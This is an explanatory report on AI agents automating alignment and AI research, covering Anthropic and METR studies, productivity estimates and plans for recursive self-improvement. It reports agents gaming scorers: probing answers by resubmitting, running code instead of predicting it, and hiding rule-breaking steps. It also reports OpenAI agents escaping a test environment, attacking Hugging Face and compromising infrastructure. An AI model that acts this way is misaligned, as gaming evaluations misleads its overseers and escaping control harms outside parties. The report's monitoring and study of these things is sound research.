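In April 2026, Anthropic published the best-known test of whether agents can devise their own experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to train it with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Researchers study this problem by having a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one.

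The weak model in this study had half a billion weights and the strong one had four billion. Both were used to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents had to train the strong model using only the weak model's judgments, many of which were wrong, and get it to perform as well as if it had been trained on correct ones.

The score was the share of the performance gap that a method closed. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct judgments. A method that gets the strong model to 75% closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 0.75.

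In the $18,000 project, nine agents closed 97% of the gap in five days, sharing their results and code as they worked. Two of the researchers had closed 23% after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, used the strong model's internal representations to guess which of the weak model's judgments were reliable. If the strong model represented several examples similarly but the weak model judged one differently from the rest, the method treated that judgment as suspect. It scored every example using this check and three related ones, then trained the strong model on the best-scoring half. Wen and colleagues described a few of the agents' ideas, including this one, as alien, and said that agents had succeeded in many research directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

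The contest favoured the agents in some ways. The two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring program. Some trained the same model many times with different random settings and kept the version that scored best, which partly rewards luck.

Some agents cheated. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and use the change in score to work out the correct answer. In a programming version of the task, the models had to predict whether code was correct, but agents ran the code instead. Wen and colleagues hadn't anticipated any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but tests on new data are better evidence that the methods work.

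Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results from those tests. The best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on programming, where people had achieved about half that. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse at programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance.

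The failure with Sonnet 4 is only weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work on large models, because the researchers tried only a simple version of one method. But the study provides no evidence that they do. Agents that search for whatever raises a score on two small models will tend to find tricks that suit those models. Human researchers who work on small models have the same problem.

People also chose a problem with an objective score, built the tests, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. For example, they suggested that one agent look at the strong model's internal workings and another try giving some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored somewhat less than 0.69, almost three times the two researchers' score. The hints therefore seem to have raised the score by around 0.3. More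 detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, agents rushed into full experiments, whereas agents left to themselves first tried a quick test that needed few resources.

A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer because the user believes something else, and obeying harmful requests that a user has disguised.

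For each kind of behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing its results. Another model checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program tested it on three to five benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

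The score was hard to raise with a trick that worked on only some benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. It then multiplied these fractions together and took a root, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case, their top-ranked method also improved the small model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents aimed at only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to others.

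For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours each. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

This comparison also favours the agents. People normally revise a method after seeing how it scores, but these researchers couldn't. A first attempt can easily fail to improve one of the benchmarks and score zero. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would look about 8 points better than it really was. Chen, Wen and Kirchner,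 who don't treat the result as a direct contest, suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Their second experiment with human ideas had a more surprising result. They started each of 30 new runs from one of the researchers' proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human proposals brought no improvement. So agents may not need an experienced researcher to tell them which method to try first, once somebody has defined the problem and the benchmarks. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research, so they all benefited from some human ideas.

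Human directions had helped a lot in the earlier study, perhaps mainly by stopping nine agents from doing the same thing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no link between the variety of methods that agents tried and how well they did. Their agents also ran on a newer model and began with a literature survey. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which change made human direction less useful.

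Cheating was rare in the second study but still occurred, and monitoring caught it in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

### Choosing what matters

In both studies, people had already picked the problem and decided how to measure success. Making those decisions well is a large part of research taste, and it is hard to test because there is rarely a known right answer. Anthropic partly got around this by looking back at its own researchers' mistakes.

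Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

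Anthropic had chosen moments when people did badly. As a check, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's step only about 20% of the time.

The two results suggest that a good researcher still chooses better than the model on most occasions. If a model chooses better 64% of the time when the researcher is making a mistake and 20% of the time when the researcher is doing well, it chooses better more than half the time overall only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions are mistakes. A good researcher makes mistakes less often than that. The model can still be useful, because a researcher who asks for its opinion and can recognise a good suggestion would avoid some of those mistakes.

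Even the improvement from 51% to 64% is a little uncertain, since chance alone could move a percentage based on 129 cases by about eight points either way. Hindsight may also have helped the models. The judge had evidence that the researcher's choice had led nowhere, but nobody tried the model's suggestion to see whether it would have led nowhere too. All of these decisions were about the next step in a project that someone had already chosen, so they don't show whether Claude could choose the project.

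METR tried a task closer to that by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work. Its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgment.

Models are also getting better at designing evaluations, which matters for self-improvement because a closed loop would need AI that can write its own tests. A year ago, METR placed the best models "clearly below the bar" for this task, and it now puts newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks like these will remain difficult to establish.

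Records of what researchers ask agents to do show a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's data for January to August 2026. Over that period, researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks and used them more at each stage of research, but agents seldom did high-level planning. This could mean that agents plan badly, or just that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. OpenAI's figures on how often agents succeed don't settle the question, partly because planning often has an uncertain outcome and, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out, the figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

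### What no company has publicly shown

As of early December 2026, no company has publicly shown a language model designing and training a frontier successor without human direction. Schlak wrote in July that AI could optimise small parts of its own software, but that no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself.

The closest public result comes from research on alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model than those in their main experiments. The agent developed further training that used only about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published training recipes use for this stage. The resulting model scored nearly as well on alignment as the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

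In this experiment, one Claude model did research that improved another Claude model near the frontier. But the research started from a model that Anthropic had already pretrained at great expense. People picked the ten behaviours and the benchmarks, and the scores cover only those ten behaviours. To produce a successor, an AI system would also have to decide what the new model should be good at, choose its design and training data, notice when an expensive training run was going wrong, and judge whether the result was good enough to replace the old model.

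A company could have gone further in private. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve for their own use any models that could speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. Twelve of the 25 mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. So the lack of a public demonstration is fairly weak evidence about what the most advanced unreleased models can do.

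### Does progress depend on research taste?

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up AI research a great deal without ever acquiring good judgment about what to research. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. People would still set the direction, but that takes only a small part of their working time. If it takes 5% and AI does the rest, each researcher could in principle direct 20 times as much work. In practice the number would be lower, because people also have to read and check what the AI produces.

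Models might also acquire taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. Anthropic points out that language models were once bad at explaining why a joke is funny and at working out what other people believe. Newer models did better on both research detours and evaluation design, which is consistent with this possibility, but the results don't show how far the improvement will go.

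Wen and colleagues go further and ask whether taste is needed at all if there are enough different ideas. If taste means picking the ideas that will work, a system that can try everything doesn't need it. In their example, a mathematically elegant method of estimating which labels are correct may do worse than a simple one in which the model learns from its own output, so a researcher with refined taste might choose the worse method.

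This argument is convincing when each experiment takes little compute. In the study of alignment failures, each attempt used about half an hour of training on a single chip, so 150 attempts took about 75 hours of chip time. Nobody can try 150 ways of pretraining a frontier model. A company has to choose one or two, based on evidence from smaller models, and that evidence may be misleading. Taste matters most for those decisions, and so far there is no public evidence that AI makes them well.

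Anthropic's argument also assumes that people will keep setting the direction. Research can become much faster with people in that role, but the loop isn't closed. Zitong Yang, the researcher who told Der Spiegel that people still choose what an AI should improve, says a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would divide that goal into smaller tasks by itself. He says today's models can't do this. The studies so far are consistent with his view, because in each of them people divided up the work and gave the AI a task that was ready to start.

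His other objection is that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results. Der Spiegel reports that Anthropic's developers have to check Claude's code line by line because it too often invents something that doesn't work. Anthropic is more positive, saying that Claude's code is now about as good as its engineers' and that another copy of Claude reviews every proposed change. The company estimates that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. That is impressive, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but the review would still have missed the other two-thirds, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

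Checking agents' work may, for now, be less of an obstacle in research than in ordinary programming. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But they expect that to change. If agents keep optimising for results alone, they may eventually produce methods that work for reasons nobody can understand.

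Many AI researchers doubt that there is a large gap between programming and research. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 participants expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research by itself. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. One scientist at a leading AI company said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good" at machine learning research. Since the interviews, which took place more than a year ago, models have improved much more clearly at programming than at choosing what to work on, which is some evidence against the scientist's view.

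Anthropic describes one way that models could combine the two abilities. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, and there is none for good judgment. The problem in the first study was how to train a strong model on a weaker judge's imperfect feedback. A general solution would let people train models to judge research even when people's own judgments were often wrong. Anthropic gives the example of teaching Claude to plan research projects. Agents could then help develop the training that gives later agents better judgment. But the method would have to work on the most capable models, and the only one the researchers tried on a production model made no measurable difference.

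## How much is AI already speeding up AI development?

The best public estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the difference. AI companies also publish much larger numbers, such as an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but these don't measure how fast models are improving. Lines of code are the weakest evidence, since a company can write more code without getting a better model any sooner. Researchers' estimates of their own productivity are somewhat stronger evidence, and records of which work AI does are stronger still. Growth in the test scores of successive models is the strongest, because it measures the models directly.

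### Code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may understate Claude's share, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author, and automatic tools produced some of the code not credited to Claude.

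The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up development. If engineers decided exactly what every line should do and Claude only typed it, Claude would write all the code but save them little more than the time spent typing.

The amount of code per engineer is more informative. It stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Such counts can rise without a matching gain in productivity. GitHub, the platform that stores most of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026, but few people would say that programmers had become 14 times as productive.

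Some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes made its service more reliable but didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

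In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times as much code might affect research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of his model, output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Some of his colleagues disagree with the model.

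This result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If code replaces other work poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would have moved their time to other tasks as coding got easier, and would now spend 17% of it on code. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to code 23 times faster, and their total output would rise 2.75-fold. If the elasticity is 3, they would spend 95% of their time coding. They would need to code only 4.2 times faster, and their total output would rise about 3.1-fold.

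Other assumptions affect the estimate more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this reduces Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses about 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher to about 2-fold. Researchers may also write code that contributes almost nothing, partly because writing it with an agent is fun.

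Kwa estimates the gain at a factor of about 2.5. The true figure could be higher if AI also helps with tasks other than coding. In the simplest version of the calculation, a 1.3-fold speed-up of those tasks would raise the gain from 2.8 to 3.2.

A 2.5-fold gain per researcher speeds up research as a whole by less than 2.5 times, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.5-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.7 times faster. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with less than a doubling in the pace of research. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the gain from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress.

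### Researchers' own estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if it considered the poll low-effort.

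People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Some of them had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, and the tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up researchers now. It is still a good reason to distrust estimates that nobody has checked.

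METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR 2026). If the developers whom AI helps most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

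METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked about speed and value separately. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a working week does that task about 40 times faster, but if the dashboard adds little to the project, the researcher's work that week is hardly more valuable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

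If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, and the same gap applied to them, their fourfold estimate would mean a gain in value of roughly 1.9 to 2.7 times. That is close to Kwa's figure, though both calculations are rough.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

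Small surveys are even worse evidence. Anthropic used one with fewer than 20 respondents to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence of this, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Which work AI does

A company can also record how much of its research AI does. Anthropic's September 2026 figure of 26% for the work that Claude "leads" comes from such an index, which uses Epoch AI's levels of automation to describe how much of a task people still do. At a low level of automation, an engineer investigating why a training run has slowed down might ask Claude only for a script or two. At the fully autonomous level, Claude would do the whole investigation without supervision.

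Claude did none of the work at the fully autonomous level. The share it led was less than 1% in February and has since risen enough that the increase probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic works. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Claude did most of the rating. If Claude overrates its own role by a constant amount, the trend would still be about right, but if a newer Claude rates more generously than an older one, the trend would be exaggerated.

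The index is also a poor basis for a forecast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. But companies have probably handed over the easiest work first, and models are weakest at judging what to research.

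OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long its agents run, not how much useful work they do. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time OpenAI's people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the count includes agents running at the same time and the subagents they start. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's figures cover people in research support jobs as well as researchers.

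How often people had to step in is more revealing. In the August figures, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In OpenAI's November data, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software.

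These results suggest that a researcher can leave an agent to watch a training run overnight but still has to stay involved in difficult engineering. A high average across tasks can hide this difference. If agents did 79% of the monitoring but only a quarter of the difficult coding, a project that needed both would still have to wait for the coding. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would lag behind its measures of agent use.

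### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains much of this lag. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes nine days, but the other ten days are unchanged, so the project takes 19 days. It is about 5.3 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

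1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | If that work is 10 times faster | If that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The work that AI doesn't speed up soon matters more than how fast the AI is. Speeding up the 90% a hundredfold instead of tenfold would cut the project from 19 days to 10.9. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 99% of the work would also cut it to 10.9 days. After that, even infinitely fast AI could save less than another day in the first case, but it could cut the project to one day in the second.

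Anthropic's bottleneck in human code review is an example. Its staff also have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Automatic review may relieve the review bottleneck, but the law would then apply to whatever work people still had to do.

As the first row of the table shows, if the work behind the 26% figure used to take 26% of everyone's time and Claude now did it instantly, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times faster. For the research to go twice as fast, Claude would also have to help a lot with work that people still lead. The calculation is approximate because the law applies to a fixed list of tasks, and researchers with fast agents may organise a project differently, for example by trying ten simple experiments instead of planning one carefully.

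### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best way around these problems is to measure how quickly the finished models improve. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do this using the company's internal data. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

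METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the project between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined surveys, benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

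The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. If scores rise by the same number of points each year, progress on this scale is steady, and a steeper line means faster progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
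|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025, central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range from other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

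The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9 times that rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of normal progress in one.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the scores. The wider range goes down to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

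The shape of the change is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that the data also fit well with a sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A one-time change, such as a much larger model, could cause such a jump. Mowshowitz notes that data from the public models alone could support a jump with no lasting change of pace, but that data from the unreleased models doesn't. Some acceleration therefore seems likely either way, though a jump would explain part of the 1.9.

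Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities that seemed to come from models that reason at length before answering. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, then AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times.

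Outsiders can't check the reasons for that 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

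METR disclosed other facts that bear on its independence. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment far more than they would with a normal scientific paper, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

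Anthropic's own figures agree with METR's, although the two aren't independent, because METR used the company's data. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

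The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed its early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In an amended share filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

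METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. The assessment still covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

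### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in three steps.

Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each normally provides two doublings a year, for a total of four. Progress twice as fast would mean eight. If compute still provided only two, better methods would have to provide six, three times as many as before. Cotra's own assumptions give a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

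Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute doesn't grow any faster, research labour has to increase by the square of the increase in progress, so two to three times as much progress requires four to nine times as much labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even maintaining a doubled pace requires more and more labour. Cotra estimates that after several months of fast progress, AI must be multiplying researchers' work about tenfold. She compares this to giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

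Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. Their reports agree with her estimate but don't strongly support it, because such reports have been far wrong before. Her estimate is also much higher than Kwa's 2.5, even though his figures are only a few months older.

Several explanations are possible. AI's help may have grown very quickly between spring and autumn, or AI may help researchers with a lot of work other than coding, which Kwa left out of his central estimate. It's also possible that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or that research depends less on labour than Cotra's formula implies. There isn't enough public evidence to choose between these explanations, and a tenfold gain is best treated as a consequence of Cotra's assumptions, not as a measurement.

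### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

AI can make research much faster without making progress keep accelerating. Suppose research with AI is twice as fast as research without it, and new models don't change that. A company using AI would then make two years' worth of progress every year. It would move far ahead of a company without AI, but its pace would stay constant.

The loop can sustain itself only if each better model adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement, without help from extra chips. METR's public chart has one line for progress before October 2025 and a steeper line for progress since. It can't show whether the loop is sustaining itself, because a permanent doubling in the rate of progress and the first stage of an explosion would look much the same so far.

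Cotra's third step provides some evidence of feedback. If holding a doubled pace takes more and more labour, and Anthropic hires people no faster than before, AI's contribution must have grown during the year. But Anthropic's compute was growing too. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by his rule of thumb raises research effort about 1.6-fold even if labour doesn't change. New chips let a company run more agents as well as more experiments. Growth in compute has therefore contributed to the feedback, and the figures don't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

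Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models must provide more research labour, the labour must increase total research effort, and the effort must produce better models. He finds strong evidence for the first stage, because two years' worth of normal progress on the index seems to have increased AI labour much more than he had expected.

He has changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that additional labour is almost useless. This doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will stop the acceleration once research is several times faster than today. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

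The third stage looks a little stronger than Davidson had thought, because factors other than AI seem to have made progress easier in late 2025. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has reason to give this stage more weight. If progress did speed up, at least one stage must be stronger than it seemed, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up considerably.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way". Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Davidson's caution seems right, because a single change of pace can't establish that the acceleration compounds.

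Repeated measurements could show whether the gains from each new model are shrinking or growing. Suppose successive models, each running on the same number of chips, made research 2, 2.5 and 2.75 times as fast as people working alone. Each gain would be half the previous one, and if that pattern continued, the speed-up would level off at three. If the figures were 2, 3 and 4.5, the gains would be growing. Estimates for Anthropic rose during 2026, from "well short of" two in April to at least 1.5 in September and 1.9 in METR's assessment. But they come from different methods, and the company had more chips each time, so they don't show which pattern its models are following.

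## Which organisations are pursuing self-improving AI, and when do they expect it?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating their own research, but both say they don't yet have AI that develops its successors without human involvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it would still work under human supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in January 2026 that AI might be building its own successors within one to two years, and he now wants laws to prevent it. Start-ups aim most openly for AI that improves itself without human involvement.

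### OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the automated researcher has become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that can work indefinitely.

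OpenAI says it reached the first goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements to judge whether it had met the goal, and its definition sets no minimum success rate. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The claim is plausible because an intern is expected to need supervision, but it gives little indication of how close OpenAI is to the second goal.

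The two systems differ mainly in who decides what to investigate. According to Kahn, the automated researcher could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision, so the company could meet its 2028 target without building AI that improves its successors without human involvement.

OpenAI is much more hesitant about full recursive self-improvement (RSI) than about automating research. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely, and that its reasons for automating research don't necessarily justify pursuing rapid self-improvement. It thinks the decision should depend on whether people can stay in control and on "informed democratic choices", which leaves open who would make those choices and how.

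OpenAI has interrupted some of its work for safety reasons. In the summer of 2026, a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while other research continued. The incidents are relevant to any plan to give AI more of the research, because these agents were doing far less than running a laboratory.

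### Anthropic

In its June essay, Anthropic says recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready. The essay describes three possible futures.

In one scenario, progress stalls. More compute and data might never give AI the judgment of a great researcher, and the next advance might have to wait for an idea as important as the transformer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far. Even if AI gets no better, Anthropic still expects major changes. In its first weeks of use, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software, more than people could quickly fix.

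In another scenario, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction, and the gains compound. Anthropic thinks current trends are leading to this scenario. A company with 100 employees might do the work of one with 10,000 or even 100,000.

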